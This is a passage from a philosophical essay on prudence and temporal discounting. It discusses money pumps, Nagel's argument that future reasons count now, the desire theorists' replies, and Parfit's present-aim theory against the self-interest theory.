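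Strotz agreed that children have to learn it, but he drew a different conclusion. He supposed that most of us are born with a tendency to overvalue the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach us to plan consistently. He suggested that people who think it foolish to discount the future at all had an especially strict training as children. Sidgwick himself had warned that opinions we hear often can pass for self-evident truths. Strotz offered little evidence for his suggestion, and even if he is right, the axiom might still be true, just as arithmetic is true even though children learn it from adults. But his suggestion makes it harder to defend the axiom just by saying how obvious it seems.

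### Choices that come round again

Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025) argue in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* that much of the hyperbolic pattern in people's discounting is what we should expect from someone trying to get as much reward as possible per unit of time. We should therefore check what people's choices show before we criticise them for discounting this way.

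A simple case shows how this could work. Suppose a bird can eat 10 units of food at once or 15 after waiting a minute. Either way, it must then fly for a minute without finding food before it gets the same choice again. The smaller meal brings in 10 units a minute, and the larger one brings in 15 every two minutes, or 7.5 a minute, so the bird does better with the smaller meal. If both waits were two minutes longer, the smaller meal would bring in 10 units every three minutes, or 3.33 a minute, and the larger one would bring in 15 every four minutes, or 3.75 a minute, so the bird would do better with the larger meal.

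These are the same numbers as the hyperbolic Ruth's, although the bird has no preference for earlier food as such. A wait matters only because the bird could use the time to get more food. In general, if the flight takes T minutes, a meal after a wait of t minutes is worth 1/(1 + t/T) times as much as the same meal at once. This is the hyperbolic formula with k = 1/T. If the bird also finds food while it flies, it loses some of that food by waiting, and the formula has an additional term.

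According to Sutlief and colleagues, people and animals don't always get this right. Animals do very well when they decide whether to take or leave a single opportunity, but when they choose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, they take the smaller one too often. Sutlief and colleagues think this is most likely because animals give too little weight to the time they spend outside the option they are considering. For example, if the flight takes three minutes but the bird treats it as one, it will eat the 10 units at once, even though it would do better to wait a minute for the 15.

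This could explain why a person chooses differently in two separate problems, one with short waits and one with long ones. It does not justify abandoning a plan halfway through. Suppose the bird faces the longer waits and has already waited two minutes. If it takes the 10 now, the whole round will still have lasted three minutes, so it does better to wait one more minute as planned. The argument also does not apply to Ruth if she chooses only once. June will come whether or not she waits, and waiting would give her 5 more units.

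### Paying to change one's mind

Suppose Ruth does reverse her plans. In March she has a voucher for the 10 units in May. A trader offers to exchange it for a voucher for 15 units in June, for a fee of 0.2 units payable at once. She accepts, because the June voucher is worth 3.75 to her and the May voucher only 3.33. In May the trader offers to exchange the June voucher for the original 10 units, for a fee of 1 unit. She accepts again, because 10 minus 1 is more than 7.5. Ruth has paid 1.2 units in fees to get the 10 units she could have had for nothing.

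Philosophers call this kind of arrangement a money pump. Ruth would have done better to keep her first voucher, however we weight the different months. The trader could not do this to an exponential discounter, who would never pay to undo an exchange merely because two months had passed. The argument's conclusion is that it is irrational to have preferences that reverse.

The trick works only if Ruth doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. If she knows in March that she will change it in May, she has no reason to pay for a June voucher that she won't keep. So we could blame her loss on a false belief about what she will do rather than on her preferences. Even if she foresees everything, she might pay up to 0.42 units in March for a June voucher that nobody will ever exchange. The trader would make money from this too, but Ruth would get what she paid for. People do much the same when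 they choose a savings plan with a poor interest rate because they don't trust themselves to save without it.

It is also unclear why vulnerability to this particular loss should matter so much. The exponential Ruth is safe from the trader's trick, but in May she would accept 8 units on the spot for a voucher worth 15 units in June. She would lose 7 units, far more than the hyperbolic Ruth paid in fees. Defenders of the argument can reply that the two losses differ in kind. The exponential Ruth gets what she prefers both in March and in May, whereas the hyperbolic Ruth ends up with something worse than her original voucher by the standards of either month. This reply is fair, but it means that the argument tests whether her choices fit together, not how well her life goes, and a defender of prudence wants to criticise the exponential Ruth as well.

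It isn't obvious that a person's choices at different times have to fit together. Podgorski gives the example of someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples. Those preferences conflict even if she has them all at once. Ruth's preferences are coherent within March and within May, and conflict only between the two months. If two sisters owned the voucher together, with one deciding in March and the other in May, and their preferences differed, the trader could collect a fee from each of them in the same way. The sisters would be wise to come to an agreement, but neither need be irrational.

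Strotz similarly compared a person over time to a family of brothers. The eldest always controls the income from an estate, and each year he dies and leaves the next in charge. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and he doubted that we could say which of them should have the final word.

The money pump was supposed to give us a reason to accept that a person ought to care now about what will happen to her later. The obvious reply, that Ruth in March and Ruth in May are the same person and that she will bear the loss herself, convinces most people but already relies on that idea. Someone who thinks that all reasons come from present desires can admit that Ruth has wasted 1.2 units, and that she should guard against such waste if she cares about it now, but still deny that she chose irrationally in March or in May. To answer him, we would have to show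 that a benefit in June already gives Ruth a reason to act in March, whether or not she cares about it yet.

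## Nagel's argument that future reasons already count now, 1970

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argues that a future benefit or harm already gives a person a reason to act, whether or not she cares about it yet. If he is right, Ruth has a reason to have her tooth filled today, because in two years she will have a reason to want the pain gone. Most of the book is about why we should help other people, but one person can act for another's sake only if the other has interests of her own. Piper (2013) explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* that Nagel therefore first asks how a person's own later interests give her reasons, and then treats the distance between people as analogous to distance in time.

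### Desires that have reasons behind them

Nagel's opponents argue from motivation. If Ruth acts, she will act today, so whatever moves her must be in her mind today. A pain two years away is not in her mind, though a desire to avoid it might be. If she has no such desire, the pain cannot move her, and so it gives her no reason to stay for the filling. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, calls this the desire theory and traces it to Hume. It is the simplest form of what Parfit called the present-aim theory.

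It appeals largely because we can find a desire behind every intentional action. Suppose Ruth's brother Sam has the same kind of cavity and has it filled at once to avoid an abscess. He clearly wants to avoid one, so it can seem that this desire gave him his reason and that Ruth, who lacks the desire, has no reason.

Nagel thinks this fails to distinguish two sorts of desire. Some desires just come over us. Sam gets hungry because he hasn't eaten, but he doesn't get hungry for a reason. If he then finds the fridge empty and wants to go to the shops, he has a reason for wanting that. Nagel calls hunger an unmotivated desire and the desire to go shopping a motivated one.

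In this example the motivated desire rests on an unmotivated one, but Nagel denies that this is always so. Sam may want to avoid the abscess because he sees that it would hurt and that this is a reason to prevent it. Seeing this would explain both his desire and his visit to the dentist, and the desire would play no part in explaining the visit. We can still truly say that he has the desire, but only because he acts as he does. Nagel calls its presence "only a logically necessary condition" of his being moved. He compares it to accepting a principle of logic. Someone who believes that the shop shuts on Mondays, and that today is Monday, will conclude that the shop is shut. She accepts the rule of inference she uses, but it is not a third belief from which she draws the conclusion.

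Philippa Foot, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy all adopted this argument. Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, thinks they were wrong to. Even if anyone who acts to bring something about must, by definition, want it, Sam's desire may still be what gets him to the dentist. It is also true by definition that every son has or has had parents, but it doesn't follow that parents play no part in producing sons. Pigden considers a more modest reading, on which Nagel wanted only to stop people from proving the desire theory by appeal to the meanings of words. He replies that Nagel needs more than this, because if human beings cannot in fact be moved without a prior desire, then someone who lacks the desire and does nothing may be hard-hearted without being irrational.

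Pigden is right that the passage does not refute the desire theory. But Nagel says there that whether a further desire always lies behind the motivated one is "the issue", so he seems to have known that he had not yet settled it. He has shown that we cannot settle it by pointing to Sam's desire, because both sides expect Sam to have it. He still needs an argument that a future reason can count without depending on a present desire.

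### Learning Italian

Nagel looks for that argument in the way reasons pass from ends to means. If thirst gives Sam a reason to drink, it also gives him a reason to put a coin in a drinks machine. Nagel observes that thirst might, through some quirk of conditioning, make a person want to put a coin in a pencil sharpener. Thirst would then cause the desire without giving the person a reason to act on it, because a pencil sharpener does not supply drinks. So even a desire theorist needs a principle that connects ends with means, and it is hard to see this principle as just one more desire.

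Suppose Sam is going to Italy in the summer and will have a reason to speak Italian when he is there. Nagel holds that he therefore has a reason to learn it now, and Piper adds that he has a reason to enrol in a beginners' class. This looks like ordinary means-end reasoning, except that the end is some months away. According to the desire theory, however, Sam has a reason to learn Italian only if learning it would serve one of his present desires. If he doesn't yet care about speaking it in the summer, the theory implies that he has no reason to start learning now, even if he knows that he will badly want to speak it in July and that July will be too late to start.

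Nagel lists three consequences of the theory that he considers absurd:

- A person may have a reason to prepare for something that he knows he will have no reason to do. Nagel imagines someone who suddenly wants to become a policeman on his thirty-fifth birthday, although he does not expect the desire to last or anything else to give him a reason to join the police by then. On the desire theory he should start preparing. Nagel thinks that any sensible person would regard such a desire as a nervous symptom and try to get rid of it.
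- A person may have no reason to prepare for something that he knows he will have a reason to do, as when Sam ignores his Italian.
- A person may have a reason to do what he knows he will have a reason to undo. Someone might long for a tattoo today, knowing that he will want to have it removed next year.

The last of these resembles Ruth's trades with the vouchers, but Nagel's criticism of someone who neglects to learn Italian applies equally to people who never reverse a plan.

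### MacIntosh's defence of the desire theory

MacIntosh denies that the theory has absurd consequences. He thinks a desire theorist can explain why it is usually sensible to provide for one's later desires. The person may already want those desires satisfied, as when someone who foresees craving a drug wants to have it ready. Or satisfying them may be a means to something else she wants. For example, a writer who plans to work this evening buys food before she is hungry because she won't be able to write on an empty stomach.

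The third way is less obvious. Suppose a woman wants a very demanding career above all, but foresees that she will come to want children and that this desire would probably ruin the career. She would still prefer a moderately demanding career to a string of temporary jobs. MacIntosh thinks she should train for the moderate one. She does not treat her later desire as a reason, but allows for it, he says, as she would for "a force of nature".

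MacIntosh also thinks that a rational person's present and later desires seldom make competing claims on her. Wanting something usually makes us more likely to get it, so our desires usually give us a reason to keep them. We may rationally replace them only when keeping them no longer helps us get what we want, or when giving them up would help more. MacIntosh gives the example of someone who loves collecting peaches until peaches become extinct. He can take up philosophy instead, and nothing he could do as a philosopher would set back his old desire to collect peaches. Some changes, such as those that come with growing older, happen whether or not they serve the person's present desires. In those cases, MacIntosh thinks she should act on the old desire while she has it and on the new one afterwards, and is never bound by both at once. He concludes that the desire theory "makes prudence rational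 where it is rational".

This is a good answer in the case of the careers, and Nagel recognised that people who expect their values to change are difficult for his view. It is less convincing about Ruth. If she is looking forward to a wedding in two years, and an abscess would spoil it, MacIntosh can say that she has a reason to have the filling. But if the abscess wouldn't interfere with anything she now wants, he has to say that she has no reason. He compares a person's tendency to acquire an unwelcome later desire to "a psychological frailty" that she must deal with. That seems a fair description of a craving for a drug, but a strange one of wanting an abscess to stop hurting. Ruth also dislikes pain whenever she has it, so she isn't going to change her mind about it. She lacks any concern about a pain that hasn't started.

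So MacIntosh accepts the consequence that Nagel finds absurd, but explains why it is rarer than it looks. A desire theorist can fairly say that Nagel needs to explain what is wrong with this consequence, not just call it absurd.

### The present as one time among others

Nagel begins by claiming that we can always state a reason in general terms. If Ruth has a reason to take an aspirin because it will stop a headache, the same reason can be present on other occasions and can support other acts that serve the same end, such as buying the aspirin beforehand. A timeless reason, as Piper sets out Nagel's idea, is a reason to promote an end with no restriction on the date of the acts that promote it, though an act that comes after the end is too late. A dated reason holds at a particular time, as when Ruth says that she has a reason to take an aspirin now. Nagel doesn't object to dated reasons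 themselves, but he thinks that they derive from timeless ones and that it is a mistake to accept only dated reasons.

We can put the disagreement as two rules:

- Desire theory: at any time t, a person has a reason to promote whatever she desires at t.
- Nagel: if a person has a reason at any time for something to happen, she has a reason at every earlier time to help bring it about.

To defend his rule, Nagel appeals to what it is to think of oneself as a person who lasts through time. His argument runs roughly as follows:

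1. When the abscess comes, Ruth will judge, "I have a reason to stop this pain." In making that judgement she will not just be recording a fact about herself. She will be accepting a justification for doing something.
2. Today she can judge of the same pain, "I will have a reason to stop it", and in ten years she can judge, "I had a reason to stop it." These judgements differ in tense, but they have something in common, which we can state without tense: on that date, Ruth has a reason to stop the pain.
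3. If Ruth sees herself as one person who lasts through time, she regards the present as only one of the times in her life, and no more real than the others. She must then be able to judge what she has reason to do without relying on which time happens to be the present.
4. Suppose she accepts only dated reasons. Then when she judges today that she will have a reason to stop the pain, she accepts a fact about a later date, but no justification for doing or wanting anything. Her judgement about the future lacks the very element that made her judgement in step 1 a judgement about reasons.
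5. So she cannot judge her future in the way that she judges her present. Nagel calls this condition dissociation. She treats the later stages of her life as if they were less real than the present one, or not quite hers.
6. A person who is not dissociated must therefore accept timeless reasons, and her future reasons already count.

On this account, prudence is the practical expression of seeing the present as one time among others, rather than a desire for a happy life that most people happen to have. Nagel thinks a dissociated person would have no reason to prepare for the future or to regret having ignored reasons in the past.

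If Nagel's argument works, it should also apply to consistent discounters, whom the money pump could not exploit. If Ruth discounts exponentially, she gives the June benefit much less weight in March than she will in June, and a tenseless judgement can include only one of these weights.

### What moves a prudent person

Sam's reason to learn Italian holds on Monday as much as on Tuesday, so it cannot explain why he enrols on Tuesday rather than Monday. Piper thinks this leaves Nagel with an awkward choice. Nagel might say that Sam's present belief about the summer moves him to enrol. But if that belief is only an event in Sam's mind that happens to cause an action, acting on it is no more rational than acting on a craving. Piper points out that daydreams and stray associations can also cause desires without justifying them. Alternatively, Nagel might say that the future reason itself moves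 Sam. But a reason is not an event, and it is hard to see how it could cause one.

Piper agrees with Nagel that reasons are timeless, but she doubts that timelessness is enough to make anyone act without some present thought, belief or expectation. She adds that Nagel has not ruled out that what moves people is a present desire to secure their own interests, including future ones. She concludes that Nagel has not shown that people can act without a present mental event to move them, but has at least suggested that this event need not be a desire.

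Piper also asks when a timeless reason begins. She discusses a woman who needs to get to Chicago and learns on 15 May that there will be an airline strike. Nagel holds that reasons must be able to motivate people, and the strike could not have motivated her to arrange other transport before she knew about it. So her reason seems to begin on 15 May, in which case it isn't timeless. Piper suggests that Nagel should say instead that the woman had the reason all along but could not know it until then, which would make it an objective reason.

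Nagel can also use this suggestion to answer part of the worry about motivation. What Ruth has reason to do is a separate question from what would get her to do it. Even if nobody ever acts without a prior desire, a person who lacks the desire might be failing to respond to a reason she has. But Nagel then can't use facts about what moves people to support his view, and his case against Ruth depends entirely on the argument about dissociation.

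### Whether a fixed standard can survive a threat

MacIntosh makes the more ambitious objection that reasons cannot be necessarily timeless. He uses a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. The leader of a nuclear power wants as few people as possible to come to harm, which is a good desire by any timeless standard. Her enemy will probably attack unless she sincerely wants to retaliate, and the enemy can tell if she is bluffing. Retaliation would do no good, since everyone on her side would already be dead. To prevent the attack, she has to acquire a desire to do something terrible and pointless.

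As MacIntosh interprets Nagel, the leader should do whatever leads to the best result, which means acquiring the desire, but she should also desire only what is good, which means not acquiring it. MacIntosh concludes that any theory with a fixed standard for both acts and desires will sometimes give contradictory advice. He thinks we can avoid this only by letting the standard change when the leader's old desires require her to adopt new ones. What it is rational for her to want will then depend on the time.

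MacIntosh acknowledges that most philosophers would say the leader had a good reason to make herself irrational. They would say her new desire is useful to have, but what she desires is still bad, just as a comforting belief may still be false. MacIntosh replies that Nagel cannot so easily separate whether a desire is good to have from whether its object is good. Nagel thinks every action involves a desire, so when he requires people to bring about good results, he also requires them to have the desires that go with doing so.

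That may well be a problem for Nagel's own formulation. But MacIntosh concludes only that reasons are not *necessarily* timeless, and nobody is threatening to harm Ruth if she wants to avoid a toothache. Her future pain could give her a reason today even if the leader's case is an exception.

### Believing in one's future without caring about it

Ruth can object more simply that she isn't dissociated. She has no doubt that the abscess will be real and that it will be hers, but she doesn't mind it yet.

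Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a young mountaineer with a similar attitude. He jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff without a rope, knowing that he might fall and be disabled, and that he would then curse his younger self for the rest of his life. When someone tells him that a feeling of freedom isn't worth life in a wheelchair, he says that he couldn't care less. He may be a fool, but he does not seem to think that his life in a wheelchair would be any less real than his life now.

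Nagel can answer that dissociation means accepting the facts about one's future without accepting that they justify anything now, as the mountaineer does. But then "dissociation" is only another name for the mountaineer's lack of concern, and we cannot use it to show that he is irrational. Nagel needed to find a further mistake, such as a false belief about what is real, and the mountaineer need not be making one.

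The trouble lies in step 4, where Nagel assumes that if Ruth sincerely judges that she will have a reason, she must accept a justification for doing or wanting something today. A desire theorist need not agree. He can accept the tenseless judgement that on a certain date Ruth has a reason to stop the pain, and add that it is a reason to act on that date. He can also point out that most people hardly mind a toothache they had last year, although they don't doubt that it was real.

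Shemmer makes a related point in reply to David Sobel, who thinks that all reasons come from desires, but not only from present ones. In 2011 Sobel proposed a rule for transferring reasons: if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help herself get it. He defended this partly on the ground that she is the same person at both times. Shemmer objects that he has no reason to celebrate today the birthday he will have in ten years, even though it will be his own.

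The example is slightly unfair to Sobel and Nagel. Neither would tell Ruth to take painkillers today for an abscess that hasn't started. They would tell her to do what will help when the time comes, just as people book restaurants ahead of their birthdays. But Shemmer is right that, although all the reasons in Ruth's life are hers, it remains an open question which she should attend to at which time.

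Still, Sobel's proposal makes Ruth's position harder to defend. If someone can hold both that reasons come from desires and that future reasons count now, Ruth cannot defend herself just by quoting Hume. In two years she will strongly desire relief. To deny that this gives her a reason today, she has to say that only present desires count and explain why the present is special. Shemmer thinks that present desires are the only fundamental source of reasons, but admits that assuming this in an argument against Sobel would be circular. Nagel has found an assumption in the desire theory that its defenders rarely argue for, though he has not shown that Ruth contradicts herself.

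### From other times to other people

Nagel then repeats the argument with people in place of times. Just as the present is only one time among others, each of us is only one person among others. When a man with a burn judges that he has a reason to stop his pain, he accepts a justification for acting. If he judges that the woman in the next bed also has a reason to stop her pain, but doesn't accept that this justifies his doing anything, Nagel accuses him of practical solipsism, the counterpart of dissociation. In 1970 Nagel concluded that every genuine reason is a reason for everyone.

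Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, argues that Nagel's argument for altruism fails and that any argument of its kind must fail. The argument faces much the same difficulty as his argument about prudence. Piper notes that a vivid sense that other people's troubles are real can make a person feel overwhelmed and withdraw instead of helping.

Nagel later gave up part of the conclusion. Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, adopts Parfit's terms "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral". A reason is agent-relative if we cannot state it in general terms without referring back to the person who has it. A reason for everyone to do what is in his own interest would be agent-relative, while a reason for everyone to reduce the amount of misery in the world would be agent-neutral. Nagel still thought that pain gives everyone an agent-neutral reason to want it to stop, but he now denied that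 all reasons are agent-neutral. Das (2003), in *Prudence, Identity, and Value*, notes that this was the one of the 1970 book's two conclusions that Nagel abandoned; the other was that reasons are timeless.

By 1979 Nagel also claimed less for arguments of this sort. Hume had written that a person could prefer the end of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason. Nagel replies that someone with this preference need not contradict himself or believe anything false, but is still unreasonable. He admits that he finds it hard to argue that pain is bad whoever has it, because he thinks this is self-evident and has nothing more certain to support it with. Someone could defend prudence in the same way, by telling Ruth that the abscess will be awful and that this is her reason to prevent it. That may be true, but it is also Sidgwick's position, and Ruth is no more likely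 to accept it from Nagel than from Sidgwick.

Once Nagel had given up the claim about persons, he could allow that some reasons hold at every time in a person's life but only for that person. According to the self-interest theory, our strongest reasons are all of this kind. Parfit later used Nagel's parallel between times and persons to attack that theory.

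## Parfit's present-aim theory and his first argument against self-interest, 1984

Nagel treated the view that only present desires give reasons as a single theory, and he thought its consequences absurd. In the second part of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the view comes in several versions, and that the best of them is better than the self-interest theory. Sauchelli, in *Introduction to the Collection*, counts three main arguments there. The first, by far the simplest, is that it can be rational to care about some things at least as much as about one's own well-being. Parfit presented it under the title "The best objection to the self-interest theory". The other two concern the structure of the self-interest theory and people's attitudes to time.

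### Three versions of the theory

Parfit distinguishes the versions by the desires to which they appeal:

- Instrumental: a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the desires she has now.
- Deliberative: she has most reason to do whatever would best achieve what she would want, at the time of acting, if she knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences. A fact is relevant if learning it would change her desires.
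- Critical: some desires are irrational in themselves and give no good reason for acting, and reason may require others. If a person knows the facts, is thinking clearly and has a set of desires that is not irrational, she has most reason to do what would best fulfil those of her present desires that are not irrational.

On the critical version of the present-aim theory, a set of desires can be irrational even if each desire in it is acceptable, as with circular preferences among apples, oranges and bananas. A set can also be irrational because it lacks a desire that reason requires.

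Parfit uses "desire" to cover intentions, projects and other aims, but not desires for mere means. If he wants to join a library only to meet a beautiful librarian, and a friend introduces them, he has no unfulfilled desire. Stronger desires count for more, though several weaker ones can together outweigh the strongest. Parfit also uses "irrational" broadly to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree.

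Suppose Ruth has never had a bad toothache. She pictures an abscess as a dull ache, and she would rather have that in two years than the drill today. On the instrumental version, she has most reason to go home, because that would best fulfil her actual desires. On the deliberative version, what she has most reason to do depends on what she would want if she knew how an abscess feels. If she would then want the filling, she has most reason to stay, even though she now wants to leave.

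Suppose the dentist explains everything and Ruth imagines the pain vividly, but she still doesn't care about it, because it is two years away. The instrumental and deliberative versions now both imply that she has most reason to go home. If we add to the critical version the claim that reason requires people to care about their own future pain, it implies that Ruth has a reason to have the filling whether or not she cares. Without some such addition, it has the same implication as the deliberative version. We therefore can't apply the critical version to Ruth until we have decided which desires are irrational and which ones reason requires.

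A deliberative theorist might say that nobody who thought clearly would be indifferent to an abscess. Parfit replies that this is either a definition or a prediction. If we define clear thinking so that it excludes such indifference, we have already judged the indifference irrational, which is what the critical version allows us to do. If it is a prediction, it is hard to know whether it is true, and a complete theory should still let us criticise any exceptions. The deliberative theorist can insist that surviving full reflection is what makes a desire rational. But then he has to accept that someone who still preferred the end of the world to a scratched finger after full reflection could have most reason to use a doomsday machine.

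### How a desire could be irrational

Hume thought a desire could be unreasonable only if it involved a mistaken belief. Parfit thinks Hume held this view because he took reasoning to be concerned only with truth and falsity. Parfit replies that we also have reasons for acting, so a desire may be irrational because it gives us no reason to act on it.

Someone's reason for reading a book is usually that it is witty or explains something, not that she wants to read it. Her reason may still depend on a desire. If she doesn't want to know the causes of the First World War, a book's explaining them gives her no reason to read it. But some people might want something that is in no respect worth wanting. Parfit imagines someone who wants to suffer great pain at some future time, even though he won't enjoy it, it won't relieve any guilt, and he will badly want it to stop. Most of us would call that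 desire irrational. Parfit's best-known example, a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, has its own literature.

Parfit thinks that likes and dislikes of sensations, unlike desires, cannot be irrational. He loves cold showers, for example, while other people hate them, and many people can't bear the sound of squeaking chalk. An irrational desire can still give someone a reason indirectly. If a claustrophobic man knows that he is perfectly safe in a small room, his desire to get out may be irrational, but it makes him intensely dislike being there, and this dislike gives him a reason to leave.

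We therefore can't criticise Ruth for hating the drill, any more than we could criticise her for hating the abscess when it came. We can only criticise her for preferring the worse of the two pains. Parfit thinks the charge of irrationality is most plausible when it concerns preferences of this kind, but even then a person may have a defence. She may be doing penance, for example, or trying to toughen herself. Ruth has no such defence, and says only that the abscess is two years away.

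### A war on two fronts

Parfit describes the self-interest theorist as fighting a war on two fronts, against morality and the present-aim theory. Morality may require a person to sacrifice her own interests for other people, while the present-aim theory allows her to sacrifice them for whatever she now cares about most. To resist morality, the self-interest theorist must explain why a person may give special weight to her own life. A present-aim theorist can then ask why she may not also give special weight to what she wants now. Sidgwick had noticed this when he put his question to the egoist.

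In Parfit's terms, a theory "survives" if it is rational to act on it, and "wins" if it is the only one that survives. With three theories there are eight possible outcomes, from all three surviving to none. The self-interest theorist needs his theory to win, because he claims that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. If the present-aim theory also survives, it will sometimes be rational to do that. Parfit therefore thinks a draw would damage the self-interest theory almost as much as a defeat.

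People may overlook the present-aim theory because they assume that anyone who knew the facts and thought clearly would most want what was best for themselves. The deliberative version of the theory would then always recommend the same acts as the self-interest theory. Parfit argues that this assumption is either false or trivial. It is false if it describes what people actually want, since some people do their duty knowing that it will be worse for them. It is trivial if we define clear thinking so that these people must be thinking unclearly. The theories can conflict even if a person's good consists in the fulfilment of all her desires over her whole life. Her strongest desires may change, so the act that best fulfils her present desires may not best fulfil her desires over her whole life.

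Parfit also warns against relying on cases like Ruth's. Her choice affects nobody else, so if she makes things worse for herself, she makes the outcome worse for everyone concerned, and we may be criticising her for that. But a self-interest theorist can't use this criticism, since he thinks it is often rational to make the outcome worse, provided that the harm falls on someone else. In cases like Ruth's, Parfit says, the self-interest theory appears "in borrowed robes". To see whether it is plausible in its own right, we should look at cases where it conflicts with morality.

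### The first argument

We can set out the argument in five steps:

1. According to the self-interest theory, a person is irrational if he knowingly makes his own life go worse, however much he cares about something else.
2. This is true only if concern for one's own interests is supremely rational, so that it is irrational to care as much about anything else.
3. Some other desires are no less rational than concern for one's own interests.
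4. Someone who knows the facts and is thinking clearly may want, all things considered, to fulfil one of these desires at his own expense.
5. It is then rational for him to do so, although he knows that it will be worse for him. So the self-interest theory is false.

A self-interest theorist might reject the second step because his theory is about acts, not desires. He could admit that a desire is rational and still call it irrational to act on it when doing so will be worse for oneself. Parfit finds this reply weak, because if someone has made no mistake of fact or logic, and nothing is wrong with what he most wants, it is hard to see what could be wrong with his doing it. A self-interest theorist can accept that acting on such a desire is rational and still keep his theory, but he must then claim that no other desire is as rational as concern for one's own interests.

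To support the third step, Parfit describes a case he calls My Heroic Death. He chooses to die painfully to save several other people. He knows all the facts, and this is what he most wants to do. If he let the others die, he would feel no remorse, and the rest of his life would be well worth living. Parfit adds these last details to rule out the reply that dying would be better for him. On the self-interest theory, his choice is irrational. Parfit thinks that wanting to save the others is no less rational than wanting to save himself, at least when the sacrifice is admirable or is his duty.

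Parfit makes the same claim about some desires for achievement. An artist's strongest desire may be to create a masterpiece, and a scientist's to make a fundamental discovery. Suppose a composer could finish a great opera only by working through an illness, losing most of her friends and enjoying very little of the time she has left. If she knows this and goes on writing, Parfit would say that she need not be irrational, even if an easier life would be better for her. But he thinks some ambitions may well be irrational, such as wanting to stay down a cave longer than anyone else or to become famous by assassinating someone.

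Parfit admits that he has not proved the third step, which is the important one. He expects some readers to find it implausible, but thinks their reaction is weak evidence against it, because people have been hearing the self-interest theory for more than two thousand years. Christian writers had no reason to question the theory, since they believed wrongdoers would go to hell, so acting morally was always in a person's own interest. But a self-interest theorist could explain our admiration for heroes in a similar way. Every community benefits if its members admire people who die for it, so we would probably hear such people praised whether or not they were rational.

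### What the argument rests on

Adams (1989), in his long review *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, finds this argument convincing and considers it the best of Parfit's objections to the self-interest theory. But he describes it as a simple appeal to intuition, and he notes that Parfit himself wrote in 1986 that it "hardly deserves the name" of argument. Parfit's more elaborate arguments about time persuade Adams much less. Parfit asks the self-interest theorist to justify treating the difference between people as important and the difference between times as unimportant. Adams does not see why someone who finds the theory intuitively plausible should have to do so. Parfit himself offers no argument for his view that pain matters in a way that the smell of eucalyptus does not.

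Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, also relies on the example of the hero. He sees no fair, undogmatic ground for calling a fully informed and admirable choice irrational. He thinks only an extremely compelling theoretical argument for the self-interest theory could outweigh such a case. He adds that philosophers now overwhelmingly reject the theory.

Adams also thinks Parfit is too lenient toward the self-interest theory. Parfit had argued that people who are never willing to do what is worse for themselves often have worse lives, because they can't care wholeheartedly about their friends or their work. On the self-interest theory, this unwillingness is the most rational disposition, but the theory also implies that such people should try to lose it. Parfit does not think the theory fails here, because acting as it recommends does not make anyone's life worse. Adams replies that we assess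 dispositions as well as acts. If I want to be rational, and then learn that it would be rational to try not to have the most rational disposition, I may well stop caring about being rational in that sense.

### Hooker's defence of the self-interest theory

The most detailed defence of the self-interest theory comes from Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, an Oxford thesis that Parfit supervised. Hooker objects to using cases like the heroic death to choose between the two theories, because in such cases morality supports the present-aim theory. We might think the hero acts rationally only because saving lives is a moral reason, which a person could have whatever he wanted. This is a fair point about what should replace the self-interest theory, but it does not help that theory, which is false if the hero is rational for any reason at all.

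Hooker therefore turns to achievement, and imagines a novelist, John, who cares more about writing a great novel than about having the life that is best for him. Many people would say that John need not be irrational. Hooker considers three ways a self-interest theorist might respond.

On one version of the self-interest theory, an act is rational if it comes from a pattern of concern that makes the person's life go best overall. If John is better off for caring so much about his writing, his sacrifices for it are rational. But it can also be in someone's interest to be a person who always carries out his threats, since other people will then usually give in. Suppose a man becomes such a person, and one day somebody ignores his threat. Carrying it out will hurt everyone involved, himself included, and won't help his reputation, because he will never again deal with anyone who hears of it.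 Carrying out the threat is plainly irrational, although it was prudent to become someone who would. Hooker concludes that this version of the theory fails.

Another response explains away our sympathy for John. We may be better off believing that it is rational to sacrifice ourselves for our work, since we will then care about it enough to enjoy its rewards. If so, the self-interest theory itself implies that we should hold this belief, and our holding it is no evidence against the theory. Hooker finds this interesting but unconvincing. Our ancestors would have had to deceive themselves on a large scale or teach their children a theory they privately rejected, and he knows of no historical evidence that they did either.

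Hooker's preferred response depends on what is good for a person. If only pleasure is good for John, or only the fulfilment of his desires over his whole life, it seems rational for him to care more about the novel than about his own good. But we might accept an objective list that includes achievement, friendship, knowledge and perhaps the appreciation of beauty. On that view, writing a great novel is one of the best things that could happen to John. Parfit had replied that John might have to give up most of the other goods on the list, and so would still be worse off. Hooker answers that this assumes a good life must contain roughly equal amounts of every good. On what he calls a "specializing" conception, a magnificent achievement can make up for having less of the rest.

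Hooker says that an example would defeat this version only if it met three conditions. The person must clearly make her life worse by pursuing one good at the expense of the others, she must have at least as much reason to do this as not, and her reason must not be a moral one. He cannot think of such a case, but Chappell suggests how there could be one. Even if achievement is good for the person who achieves something, she may reasonably care about it out of proportion to what it adds to her life.

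Suppose an architect has nearly finished her best design when she realises that a rival could improve it. She hands it over, knowing that the rival will get the credit, because she wants the building to be as good as possible. She loses the achievement as well as the credit, so her life seems to go worse even on the specializing conception, but she does not seem irrational. Hooker might reply that she has a moral reason, because a better building benefits its users. But then it is rational for her to sacrifice her own interests for moral reasons, which a self-interest theorist must also deny.

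That would not trouble Hooker. He concludes only that Parfit has not shown the present-aim theory to be superior, and later in the thesis he argues that moral requirements give people reasons regardless of what they want. He would thus reject the self-interest theory where it conflicts with morality, while defending it against the present-aim theory.

### The Egoism of the Present

Because the present-aim theory appeals to present desires, it can be mistaken for what Parfit calls the Egoism of the Present, the view that one should look after one's present self and ignore the rest of one's life. The hedonist form of this egoism implies that each person has most reason to do whatever will most improve his present state of mind.

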